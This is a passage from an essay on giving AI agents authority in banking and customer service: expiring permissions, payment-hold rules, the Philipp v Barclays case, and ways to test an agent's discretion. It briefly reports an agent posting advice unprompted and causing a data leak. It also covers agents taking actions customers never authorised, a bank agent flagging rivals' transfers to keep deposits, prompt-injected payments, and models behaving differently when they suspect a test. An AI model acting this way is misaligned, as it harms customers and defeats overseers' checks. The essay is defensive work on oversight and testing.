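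An agent can also cause a leak through somebody else's permissions. In March 2026, according to press reports, an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without asking the engineer first. The colleague followed the incorrect advice, which exposed a large amount of company and user data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. Limiting the agent's own access to data would not have prevented this, because the colleague changed the settings. In the terms of *AuthorityLens*, the exposure required a human participant, but that person was relying on the agent's judgment. Requiring the engineer's approval before the agent posted might have helped, if the engineer had recognised the mistake.

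### Permissions that expire

Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent powerful tools temporarily, rather than permanently or never. The agent starts with a few permissions and can request more, up to a maximum that its owner sets. Each added permission expires automatically, and until then it uses up a budget that refills over time. Before choosing how to do a task, the agent can see how much of the budget an added permission would use. Repeated requests use more of the budget.

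Some combinations are forbidden at any price. An agent may not, for example, read untrusted text, read sensitive data and have a way to send information out or change things, all in one session. If φ is the fraction of such a combination that the session already contains, the price is multiplied by:

1 / (1 − φ)

The price rises by half when one of the three elements is present and triples when two are, and the system refuses to grant the third. Giving a permission back does not reset the count, because an agent that has read a patient's file still has the contents in its context. These rules deal with the token described in *Bounded Agents*, which let an agent both read confidential documents and email outsiders.

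If the agent keeps having a legitimate need for more than its baseline, the system prompts the owner to consider raising it. Such a prompt could have helped the Norwegian hospital, where staff were routinely making exceptions. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the design, and they acknowledge that a model has no inherent reason to save its budget. The enforced maximum would still hold if the model ignored the prices.

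Their design assumes that the people who set the limits are honest. Those people are ordinary human insiders. Criminals can bribe them, they can fear dismissal, and a colleague can review their changes while they are on leave. A company that replaces hundreds of support workers with an agent has far fewer people to watch, but any of them who can single-handedly change the agent's permissions could expose every customer at once. The company should require a second person to approve such changes.

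## Whether an agent should refuse or delay what its user asks for

An agent may act against its user's wishes even when nobody has tricked it and it is doing exactly what its deployer intends. When a bank suspects that a customer is about to send her savings to a criminal, it can hold the payment while it investigates, supposedly for her own good. American and British regulators have written rules for such holds, mainly with human staff in mind, and those rules are a useful guide to what an agent should be allowed to do.

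### Rules for holding a payment

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* lets a brokerage firm place a hold on a withdrawal or trade if the customer is 65 or over, or if the firm reasonably believes an impairment prevents a younger adult customer from protecting her own interests. In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* let banks delay a payment by a customer of any age.

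| | FINRA Rule 2165 | UK regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Reasonable belief that someone has exploited the customer financially, is doing so or will try to | Reasonable grounds, established by the end of the next business day, to suspect that somebody else's fraud or dishonesty led to the order |
| Time limit | 15 business days, plus 10 if an internal review supports the belief, plus 30 if the firm has also told a state authority or court | As long as the bank's enquiries need, and at most until the end of the fourth business day after the order |
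| Notice | Within two business days, with the reason | By the end of the next business day, with the reasons and anything the customer must do |
| Who may decide | Staff in supervisory, compliance or legal roles | Not specified |
| Cost of the delay | No provision | The bank pays any resulting charges and interest |

Both rules allow holds but do not require them. Under Rule 2165, the firm must notify everyone authorised to use the account and the customer's "trusted contact", but it may leave out anyone it suspects, such as a nephew with a power of attorney. The firm must also record who authorised the hold. Neither rule sets out a way for the customer to appeal.

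The three American periods add up to 55 business days, or 11 weeks, and they may get longer. In January, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) asked for comments on a short delay for suspected fraud against customers of any age. The version FINRA (2026) filed in August would allow 10 business days, double the original proposal. FINRA also wants to raise the maximum under Rule 2165 to 145 business days, or 29 weeks, when the authorities need more time. FINRA's October list of pending rules showed both proposals still awaiting a decision from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

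### A customer who insisted on paying

In March 2018, criminals convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that they needed to move their money to "safe accounts". The couple went to a branch of Barclays twice and sent a total of £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. Before each transfer, someone from the bank phoned Mrs Philipp, who confirmed that she wanted to go ahead. She sued, arguing that Barclays had good reason to suspect fraud and should have refused. The UK Supreme Court's summary of its judgment, *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), explains why all five justices disagreed.

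A bank making a payment acts as its customer's agent. If her instruction is clear and she has the money, the bank must carry it out promptly, and she decides whether the payment is wise. Mrs Philipp relied on earlier cases, known as the *Quincecare* cases, in which courts had said that a bank should question a suspicious instruction. But in those cases someone authorised to pay on the customer's behalf, such as a company's chairman, was stealing from the customer. Authority to act for someone doesn't include authority to defraud them, so a bank with grounds for suspicion has to check that the instruction is really the customer's. That was not in doubt for Mrs Philipp, because she had given her instruction in person.

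Her lawyers replied that she had never really intended to pay criminals. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, answered that a wish based on a false belief is still real. The person who was tricked has a claim against the fraudster, but her instruction to the bank remains valid.

The full judgment, *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, allows for an exception that could matter a lot for AI agents. If a bank knows something its customer doesn't, such as a police report about the person she is paying, it may be right to stop, tell her, and ask whether she still wants to pay. Lord Leggatt cited an Australian judge's example of a carrier who has orders to leave goods on a factory's loading platform and arrives to find the factory on fire. The court didn't decide how far this exception goes, but it said the size and destination of Mrs Philipp's payments couldn't trigger it, because she knew both.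 A bank's AI agent might often be in the carrier's position, since it could know, for example, that three other customers had already reported the same payee.

Telling the customer may not be enough. The police warned Barclays on 16 March, and the bank froze Mrs Philipp's account. Three days later, she asked to send another £250,000. When Barclays refused, she tried to persuade it by falsely claiming that she and her husband would lose a contract. She accepted that she was the victim of a fraud only after another police visit a week later. Barclays could refuse because its terms let it decline payments that it reasonably linked to fraud. Without that term, she might have been able to sue if the refusal had cost her money.

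British law has changed since the judgment. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse victims of this kind of fraud in most cases, according to *Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, a consultation by the Financial Conduct Authority. The power to delay payments came into force the same month and was meant to support that requirement. The delay power covers only sterling payments within the UK, and the reimbursement scheme also excludes international payments, so neither would have covered Mrs Philipp's transfers.

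The difference between her case and *Quincecare* may matter again when customers use their own AI agents. If a prompt injection makes a customer's agent order a payment, the customer hasn't chosen the payee, much like the company with the thieving chairman. But the agent was fooled, not dishonest, so it is unclear which precedent a court would follow.

### Evidence on training and holds

AARP, an American organisation for people aged 50 and over, has a training course for bank staff called BankSafe. In a six-month pilot covering 1,816 employees in nearly 500 branches, Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology compared staff who had taken the course with a control group. AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019) reported that trained staff saved customers an average of $865 each, compared with $70 for the control group, and reported more than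 four times as many suspected cases of exploitation.

AARP also says that the trained group saved 16 times as much in total ($900,915 against $54,384). This overstates the course's effect, because the averages imply about 1,040 trained employees and only 780 untrained ones. The twelvefold difference per employee is a fairer comparison, but it could still depend on a few large cases. One rescue of $200,000 would account for more than a fifth of the trained group's total. If the branches that took the course were already more worried about fraud, some of the difference would have appeared without it. AARP gives no figure for legitimate payments that staff held up by mistake, and a course that made staff suspicious of everybody would probably save money too.

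A randomised trial avoids the problem of who chose the training, but it tested decisions about described cases rather than real ones. Harries, Davies and colleagues (2014), in *Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse*, had 154 trainee health and social care workers judge descriptions of possible abuse. They randomly chose 78 to learn how experts used the information in such cases. The training improved the trainees' decisions, according to a later analysis, *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*. The researchers measured this improvement against experts' ratings, so the trial shows that people can learn to judge more like experts. It does not show that their decisions would save anyone money.

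Some of the few figures on holds come from Minnesota, where the law lets financial institutions hold an older or vulnerable adult's transactions for several weeks. *Temporary Account Holds to Protect Vulnerable Adults at Risk of Financial Exploitation* (DeLiema, Sommers and Binder, 2023) reports 286 referrals in 2022, 25% of which led to a hold. By 2024 there were 638 investigations, and 19% led to holds, which protected about $8 million, according to *Financial Autonomy Versus Financial Safety* (DeLiema, 2025). That is roughly $66,000 per hold. The cases without holds weren't all false alarms, since investigators sometimes stopped the scam in another way. Some of the $8 million may still have gone to criminals, because a determined victim can send the money once the hold ends.

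Gao, DeLiema and Bindra (2025), in *Financial Protection vs Autonomy*, interviewed 12 older fraud victims who had experienced a hold, or people acting for them. More than half appreciated what the institution was trying to do. Others felt it had infringed their right to run their own finances. A few suffered financially, for example because credit card companies closed their accounts as too risky. A company that learns of a hold may therefore treat the victim as a risk, a harm that the institution placing the hold doesn't see. All 12 cases involved fraud victims, so the study doesn't show how people making ordinary payments feel about a hold.

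InvestmentNews' *Edward Jones backs senior protection rules after $3 million account freeze* describes a complaint by a customer named Williams. Advisers at a Dallas office of Edward Jones, a brokerage firm, reportedly questioned his mental state and asked him for seven documents to prove his identity. He could provide only six, and the firm locked him out under a hold that could last 55 days. The firm said it looks for common warning signs, such as a dramatic change in how an older client invests or withdraws money. This is sensible, but a client who has simply decided to move his savings elsewhere will show the same sign.

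### Whom the power serves

Between 2011 and 2016, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank had set its staff high targets for selling more products to existing customers, and paid bonuses for meeting them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's order of September 2016 cited the bank's analysis, which identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised. Staff had moved some customers' money into the new accounts without their consent, and some customers paid fees as a result. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over the practice.

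These employees needed permission to open accounts, because customers often want new ones. The sales targets led them to use that permission against the customers. An AI agent has no bonus to earn, but a deployer could get the same result by telling it to increase the number of accounts per customer, or by training it on conversations that ended in a sale.

A bank could misuse holds with much less risk of anyone noticing. Suppose a customer wants to move her savings to a rival that pays more interest. If the bank judges its agent by the deposits it keeps, the agent may flag such transfers as suspicious more often than the evidence warrants, and it could give a plausible reason for each hold. A reviewer could detect this by comparing the fraud rate among held transfers to rivals with the rate among other held transfers.

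Even a bank with no such motive may hold too many payments if it has to reimburse fraud victims. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 payments are scams, averaging £2,000 each. The bank's software holds 80 of them and also, by mistake, 1% of the 99,900 honest payments, which is 999. About 93% of the held payments are therefore honest. If half of the 80 victims change their minds during the hold, the holds prevent £80,000 of losses. If the delay costs each honest customer an average of £100, perhaps because they miss a sale or a builder won't start work, those customers lose £99,900 in total, which is more than the holds save. But the bank would have had to reimburse the £80,000, and it owes the honest customers only charges and interest, which come to about £5,000 at £5 each. The bank therefore gains about £75,000, even though the holds leave the bank and its customers worse off overall.

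When a deployer's instructions conflict with a user's, OpenAI ranks the deployer's higher. Anthropic's constitution lets a deployer restrict how Claude helps users but not turn it against their basic interests. Under the constitution, Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. That last provision would rule out a secret hold, but it doesn't settle whether an announced one serves the customer.

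An agent may also be unable to tell whose wishes a message expresses. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies in which assistants built around one user came to involve other people. It notes that standard chat formats usually represent all human input as coming from a single "user", and that an assistant may mistake a third party's speech for the user's own. The review isn't about bank fraud, but the same problem arises when a criminal on the phone tells a customer what to type. The agent sees only her messages and may mistake the criminal's answers for hers.

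### Protection and paternalism

One reason to hold a payment is that a delay of a few days gives a scam victim time to calm down or talk to her family. The criminal makes the payment seem urgent, tells her to keep it secret and perhaps coaches her on what to say to the bank. A mistaken hold is also easier to put right than a mistaken payment, because a bank can usually compensate someone for a short delay, but money sent to a criminal abroad often can't be recovered. Gunther (2026), a co-author of the BankSafe evaluation, told a congressional committee that fraud losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission's database rose by 27% from 2024 to 2025.

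The case against holds is that the money belongs to the customer. People are free to make foolish investments and to lend money to unreliable sons, and a bank with a broad power to stop scams can easily interfere with these choices too. Rule 2165 also lets a firm hold a competent 66-year-old's money on a suspicion that wouldn't justify holding her 64-year-old sister's. FINRA's new proposal would reduce this unfairness by allowing holds on the sister's money as well. Interest also can't make up for some delays, such as one that makes a house purchase fall through.

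John Stuart Mill considered a similar problem in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him without really infringing his liberty, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Mill made exceptions for children, for the delirious, and for anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

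This supports a hold that lasts long enough to warn the customer, and it fits Lord Leggatt's suggestion that a bank could pass on what it knows. Continuing the hold is harder to justify once she has understood the warning and still wants to pay. Mrs Philipp, who lied to her bank so that she could send more money to criminals, probably fell under Mill's exception. The danger is that a bank or its agent will treat any customer who disagrees with it as too excited to think clearly.

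### Terms that both sides could accept

Supporters of holds mainly need time, while critics mainly want the customer to keep control of her money. A hold can largely satisfy both if it has a stated reason, a short time limit, prompt notice and a quick appeal to a person.

When a bank's agent delays or refuses a payment, the reason should be a fact about that payment that the customer may not know, such as earlier complaints about the payee. She can't respond to a reason as vague as "unusual activity", which would apply equally to someone moving her money to a rival bank. Criminals may learn something from a precise reason about how the bank detects them, so the bank can keep its methods private, but it should still tell the customer which fact caused its concern.

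The hold should end automatically after a few days. The British limit of four business days meets this condition much better than the American limit of 55. A bank that wants a longer hold should have to convince someone outside the bank. Rule 2165 only partly meets this requirement, because a firm must notify a state authority or court to get the last 30 days but doesn't need its agreement.

An agent can notify a customer sooner than either rule requires. Human staff may need a day or two to contact her, but an agent is usually already talking to her, so it can tell her immediately that it has held the payment, why, when the hold will end and how to challenge it.

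The appeal should go to a member of staff who can release the money and whose pay doesn't depend on keeping deposits. That person should phone the customer on a number the bank already has and ask whether anyone is telling her what to say. In the example of the 1,079 held payments, suppose staff could clear each honest one within an hour, reducing the average cost of the delay from £100 to £10. The total cost to honest customers would fall from £99,900 to about £10,000. Even if each review cost the bank £5, or about £5,400 in total, the holds would now save far more than they cost.

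The two sides will still disagree about a customer who hears the warning, speaks to the employee and insists on paying. I think the bank should then pay, unless it has evidence about as strong as the police warning in Mrs Philipp's case. A better solution is to let customers decide in advance. A woman who worries about scams could ask her bank to hold any payment over £5,000 to a new payee for two days and to tell her daughter. An agent that later held her payment would be following her own instruction, which largely answers the objection that holding it is paternalistic. FINRA's August proposals would help with part of this by letting a customer name a single emergency contact for all her accounts at a firm.

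An American broker could have an AI agent flag a withdrawal and collect the evidence, but Rule 2165 requires a member of staff to place the hold. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) reported that the August filing would give firms a wider choice of staff to place holds. The British regulations don't specify who must decide, so a bank could probably let software start a delay.

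Software already stops some payments. In February 2024, the British financial technology company Revolut announced a machine-learning system that declines card payments it rates as likely to be part of a scam. The app then asks the customer about the payment and can connect her to a specialist. This is close to a protective hold with an appeal to a person, although the system only scores payments and doesn't have open-ended conversations. It is hard to find a bank or broker that says it lets a language-model agent place such a hold on its own.

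## How to test an agent's discretion

Before a bank lets an agent hold payments or restore accounts on its own, the bank needs to know how often the agent will be wrong and who will be harmed. A single accuracy score isn't enough, because an agent can wrongly grant a request, wrongly refuse one, or treat two people in the same position differently, and each error harms different people.

### Fifty stolen accounts and 1,980 locked-out owners

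Suppose an account-recovery agent receives 100,000 requests, 1% of them from thieves. The agent stops 95% of the thieves and refuses 2% of the honest owners.

| | Agent grants | Agent refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Owners | 97,020 | 1,980 | 99,000 |

The agent is right in almost 98% of cases. A program that granted every request would be right in 99%, because thieves are rare, but it would give all 1,000 accounts to thieves. So the deployer has to measure separately how often the agent grants a thief's request and how often it refuses a legitimate one.

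About two thirds of the people the agent refuses (1,980 of 2,930) are owners because, as with the bank's held payments, honest people far outnumber criminals. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that someone is a criminal, so the deployer should offer the person another way to prove who she is.

A test can easily understate the share of refused people who are honest owners if it includes more fraud than the agent will meet in use. With 1,000 honest and 1,000 fraudulent requests, the same agent refuses 20 owners and 950 thieves, so owners are only 2% of those refused. Such a test still gives a good estimate of each error rate, but the tester should recalculate the totals using the real share of fraud.

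Even the two error rates can hide unequal treatment. Suppose half of the owners write fluent English and half don't, and the agent wrongly refuses 1% of the first group and 3% of the second. It turns away 495 fluent writers and 1,485 others, the same total of 1,980.

### What each mistake costs

A deployer can make an agent stricter or more lenient by changing its instructions or the proof it demands. The best setting depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Let q be the chance that a request is fraudulent, given everything the agent has learned about it. Let G be the cost of granting a fraudulent request and R the cost of refusing an honest one. Refusing costs less on average when:

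q × G > (1 − q) × R, which is the same as q > R / (R + G)

If a stolen account costs its owner £2,000 and a wrongful refusal costs her £50 in time and trouble, the agent should refuse once q, the probability that the request is fraudulent, passes 50/2,050, or about 2.4%. If a wrongful refusal means she loses the account permanently, at a cost of £500, the threshold rises to 20%. If staff can correct the mistake within an hour, so that it costs her only £10, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. Since 1% of all requests are fraudulent, the agent would then refuse any caller who hasn't given it some reason to trust her more than the average caller.

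The table compares the agent in the example with two invented alternatives. The last three columns show the total cost of both kinds of error across the 100,000 requests, each using a different cost per wrongful refusal.

| Setting | Thieves stopped | Owners refused | Total if a refusal costs £10 | £50 | £500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 85% | 0.5% | £304,950 | £324,750 | £547,500 |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | £119,800 | £199,000 | £1,090,000 |
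| Strict | 99% | 6% | £79,400 | £317,000 | £2,990,000 |

Each setting is the cheapest in one column. As with payment holds, a quick appeal to a person makes strictness affordable.

The calculation requires a good estimate of q. A language model will readily state probabilities, but the deployer has to check them against what happened. About 5% of the requests that the model rates at 5% should turn out to be fraudulent. G and R should include the owners' losses as well as the deployer's.

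### Following a written policy

The best-known tests of customer-service agents measure whether an agent obeys a company's rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline, each with a database, a policy document and tools for changing orders or bookings. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see. In one script, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her the most money. At the end, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct result, in which the agent has returned the bottle and changed nothing else. It also checks whether the agent told her the necessary figures.

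An agent that handles thousands of customers will meet the same problem many times, so Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then for one task:

pass^k = pᵏ

At 0.9 per attempt, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes a Microsoft test that repeats tasks twenty times, for which the same agent's chance would be about 0.12. (An attacker needs only one success, so for him the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of several attempts works, as in the four-attempt tests on airline agents.)

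An average of 90% over many tasks does not always mean a pass^8 of 43%. If an agent always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. A deployer would much prefer this agent, because it can send the tenth kind of task to a member of staff. To tell the two apart, testers run each task n times, count the successes c, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contain only successes:

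C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. They then average this share over all the tasks.

Agents score almost perfectly on some of the older tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a score of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 on telephone-company tasks from τ²-bench, the successor that Yu and colleagues used to test their rules. High scores on the original airline tasks are less trustworthy because 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, according to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from Princeton HAL, a Princeton University project that evaluates agents. On some of those tasks, an agent could lose marks for a correct answer. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built the benchmark, released a new version in March 2026 that included corrections to the older tasks, according to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*.

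The new version also added a much harder set of tasks at a simulated bank. The agent has to search a large collection of company documents for the relevant rules, and a typical task requires information from about 19 documents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, succeeded on 25.5% of tasks at the first attempt and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. At the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so its figures may not be strictly comparable with Sierra's.

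The pass^4 figures are more encouraging than they look. If GPT-5.5 had a 37.4% chance of success on every task, it would succeed four times in a row only 2% of the time. It did so ten times as often, so its successes were concentrated in tasks it could do fairly dependably. A bank could look for those tasks and give the agent authority only for those.

Even when testers handed over the relevant documents at launch, the best score rose to only about 40%. Sierra also found that many models took the correct actions and then added others that the customer had not authorised. For example, an agent might file a fraud dispute while replacing a card. An agent with extra authority can do a lot of damage this way, so a good test has to check the records that the agent should have left alone. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) includes such checks in a set of 555 business tasks. The sixteen systems tested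 met every requirement on between 64% and 84% of the tasks.

These scores are a weaker measure of discretion. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allowed only one outcome, and rewrote any that proved ambiguous. This makes the grading objective, but it removes the cases where a good clerk would need judgment. An agent can also do well without reading the rules closely. Without the policy document, GPT-4o's success rate in the shop fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, presumably because the shop's rules were mostly common sense. At the airline, where the rules were more arbitrary, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

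Agents seem to do worse when a request is ambiguous. CAR-bench reports the share of tasks that an agent completes in all three attempts, separately for ordinary tasks and for those in which it has to resolve an ambiguity. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80 on the ordinary tasks and 0.46 on the ambiguous ones, for which the tester also had a right answer in mind.

### Principles that agree and principles that conflict

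If a case has no single right answer, a tester can still find out whether the agent follows its principles when they agree and which ones it favours when they don't. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, did this for the data that developers use to train chatbots. The data consist of pairs of answers to the same message, and a human annotator has marked one answer in each pair as better. Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured, if either. Every pair then belongs to one of three classes:

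- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and no principle favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different answers.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

Under consensus, the principles leave the annotator no discretion. Buyl and colleagues therefore call a choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus, and define an annotator's arbitrariness as:

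choices against the consensus / all choices made in consensus cases

Human annotators made arbitrary choices in 28.9% of these cases in one dataset and 14.4% in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% and 6.9%. GPT-4o's rate was below 1%, but this means little because GPT-4o had also decided what the consensus was. The human figures may be too high, since some of the disagreements could be GPT-4o's mistakes about what a principle implies. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that such choices could also be described as the annotator misreading or ignoring the principles.

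To study conflicts between principles, Buyl and colleagues counted how often an annotator sided with each principle against each of the others. They used the counts to rank the principles, much as chess ratings rank players by the results of their games. They then compared annotators by the share of pairs of principles that they ranked in opposite orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the human annotators disagreed about 37% of pairs in the first dataset and 22% in the second. Those differences are not obviously large, because in the second dataset the human annotators' ranking when they judged safety differed from their ranking when they judged overall quality on 32% of pairs.

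The method transfers well from choosing the better of two chatbot answers to deciding who gets a refund, though the tasks are very different. The shop that lets its agent accept late returns might have one principle of sparing customers losses they couldn't avoid, and another of asking for proof of anything that costs the shop money. When the courier's own records show that a coat was stuck in a depot, both principles support accepting it, and a refusal would be arbitrary. But when a man says he is late because his mother died, the principles conflict. The shop can collect a few hundred such conflicts and see how often the agent chooses leniency.

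The shop may approve of the pattern it finds in the agent's leniency. If the agent is lenient in 80% of conflicts over £20 items and 30% of those over £200 items, it is probably doing what the shop would want. It is not doing so if it is lenient with 80% of customers who write long messages and 30% of those who write two lines, although its overall rate of leniency could be the same.

### Pairs of cases that differ in one detail

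The most direct way to find such habits is to give the agent two requests that differ only in one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's name, spelling or politeness. Suppose a tester writes two versions of each of 1,000 honest recovery requests, one in standard English and one with a learner's mistakes. The agent refuses 20 of the standard versions and 30 of the others.

With 1,000 unrelated requests in each group, a difference between 20 and 30 refusals could easily be chance. By a standard test, a difference at least this large would occur about 15% of the time if the agent treated both groups alike. Pairing the requests makes a difference in treatment much easier to detect. Suppose the agent refused both versions in 15 cases, only the standard version in 5, and only the learner's version in 15. The tester can set aside the 15 cases where the agent refused both, since they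 don't reveal a difference between the versions. If language made no difference, the other 20 should split about evenly, like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 15 would happen only about 4% of the time.

The tester also needs to send some requests twice unchanged, because a language model may answer the same message differently. If identical requests also produce 20 changed decisions in 1,000, the agent is partly deciding at random. That is unfair to the people it refuses, even if it affects every group equally.

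An agent can be consistent without being accurate. On Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent that got 32% of tasks right scored 0.69 for reaching the same outcome each time, while one that got 72% right scored 0.58. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* measures how well agents maintain their accuracy when a tester rewords the instructions, and several lose very little. But an agent could refuse different customers after the rewording and keep the same average accuracy, so the tester has to compare decisions case by case.

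Some tests vary the customer's whole personality instead of a single detail. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, an extension of τ-bench that gives its simulated customers different personalities across 218 tasks to test robustness and fairness. This is more realistic, because impatient people behave differently. It also makes a bad result harder to explain, because an impatient customer may leave out facts that a patient one would supply.

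The tester has to decide which details are irrelevant. A customer's name is irrelevant, but her location may not be, because a request from a country she has never visited is some evidence of theft. The tester also needs pairs of cases that differ in a detail that *should* change the decision, because an agent that refuses everybody would pass every test that varies only irrelevant details but fail these. For example, two customers could tell the same story, but in one case the owner's usual phone logged in an hour ago.

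### Experts and staff as the standard

For cases that require judgment, the tester has to get the right answers from people. A panel of experienced fraud investigators could read 200 recovery requests separately and say what they would do. Suppose they all agree on 160 cases and split on the other 40. The tester can fairly count any disagreement with the panel on the 160 as an error by the agent. On the 40, it makes more sense to check whether the agent refuses about as often as the experts do, and whether it recognises that the case is difficult and refers it to someone.

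Percentages of agreement can look better than they are. If two reviewers each approve 98% of requests, they will agree about 96% of the time even if they choose at random, because:

0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 0.96

A common correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts this chance agreement. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

An agent that agrees with an expert on 97% of such requests has a κ of only about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement. The tester should also calculate κ for pairs of experts. If it is no higher for them, the panel's judgments can't show that the agent is worse than the experts, and the deployer may need to write a clearer policy before running any tests.

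Invented cases also leave out whatever their authors didn't think of. To find those gaps, a deployer can give the agent the same real requests as its human staff, let only the staff's decisions take effect, and have someone investigate the cases where the agent and staff disagree. The investigator shouldn't know which decision came from the agent, because people may judge a machine more harshly or trust it more.

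This method has two limitations. The agent reads a conversation that a member of staff conducted, so the trial doesn't show what the agent would have asked or how a customer would have reacted. And when the agent and the member of staff both refuse, nobody may learn whether the person was honest, because an owner who gives up leaves no evidence. The deployer should pick some of these refusals at random and try to contact the owner through another channel.

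Published trials of this kind are scarce. Bacudo (2026), in *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment*, describes how Backbase, a banking software company, tested its own model at a large American financial institution. Over seven months, the share of customer queries the model resolved was 7.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's. The study did not compare the model with staff, and the reported gain was in queries resolved, not in how well the model used extra authority. But its sample of 3,297 interactions gives an idea of how much data a fairly long live trial can provide.

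### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a recovery trial of that size had 1% fraud. It would contain about 33 fraudulent requests, and an agent that stopped every one of them could still have a true failure rate of almost 9%. The calculation is the same as for a supervisor who samples a bank's decisions. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below f, the tester needs n independent trials without a failure, with n large enough that:

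(1 − f)ⁿ < 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. In general, n trials without a failure put the rate below about 3/n. Thieves send 1% of requests, so a tester who waited for real ones would need about three million requests to collect 30,000 fraudulent attempts.

Most published tests are far smaller. Adelante's *SupportAgentBench* (2026) sensibly gives no overall score and reports needless referrals to staff, missed referrals and forbidden actions separately. In Adelante's *gpt-5.5 for customer support agents*, GPT-5.5 referred all 24 cases that it was supposed to pass to a person, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 12%. It also took a forbidden action in 3 of 18 adversarial conversations, so its true rate on similar ones could be anywhere from about 4% to 41%.

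A deployer can generate 30,000 simulated conversations cheaply, but they may not be 30,000 independent trials. If a language model produces them all by rewording 100 basic stories, the test is closer to 100 trials with many repeats, and it provides almost no evidence of how the agent would act in a different story.

The failure rate from a random test describes honest mistakes much better than attacks, because attackers don't sample at random. Suppose one story in 10,000 fools the agent. Ordinary customers might never tell that story, but a thief who tries 500 new stories a day will find it after about 20 days on average, and then he can use it every time. For attacks, it is more useful to measure how much effort a skilled, well-paid tester needs to find a way in, and how much a thief could take before a cap outside the model stopped him.

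A model that suspects it is being tested may also act differently in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which found that in 43% of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice.

### Widening an agent's authority in stages

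Since no single test is enough, a deployer can give the agent a little authority at a time and require new evidence for each increase. It should fix the pass mark for each stage before the stage begins, so that nobody can lower it after seeing the results. For an account-recovery agent, the stages might be:

1. **Past cases.** Run the agent on several thousand old requests whose outcomes are known, eight times each, with no access to real accounts. Report the two error rates separately, and mark for referral to staff any kind of case that it gets right only some of the time.
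2. **Pairs and attacks.** Test pairs that differ in one detail, both irrelevant and relevant. Pay outsiders to deceive the agent in a copy of the system, and keep every attack that works as a permanent test.
3. **Running beside staff.** Let the agent decide real requests without acting on them, and have a panel investigate the disagreements.
4. **Proposals.** Let it propose recoveries for staff to approve, with some deliberately bad proposals mixed in to check that staff are reading them.
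5. **Reversible decisions.** Let it restore accounts alone when the usual proof is present. If the owner needs a new email address, the change waits two days while the old address receives a warning, so that the real owner can stop it.
6. **Wider limits.** Raise one limit at a time, such as the number of accounts the agent may restore in a day, and keep sending a random sample of its decisions to the panel.

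At the fifth and sixth stages, the deployer can tie the agent's limits to its record. This is easiest with money. Suppose reviewers have checked n randomly chosen refunds and found no mistakes, so that the error rate is probably below 3/n. If the agent will make N refunds a month, and the shop can afford to lose B a month to the agent's mistakes, the limit L on each refund should satisfy:

N × (3/n) × L ≤ B

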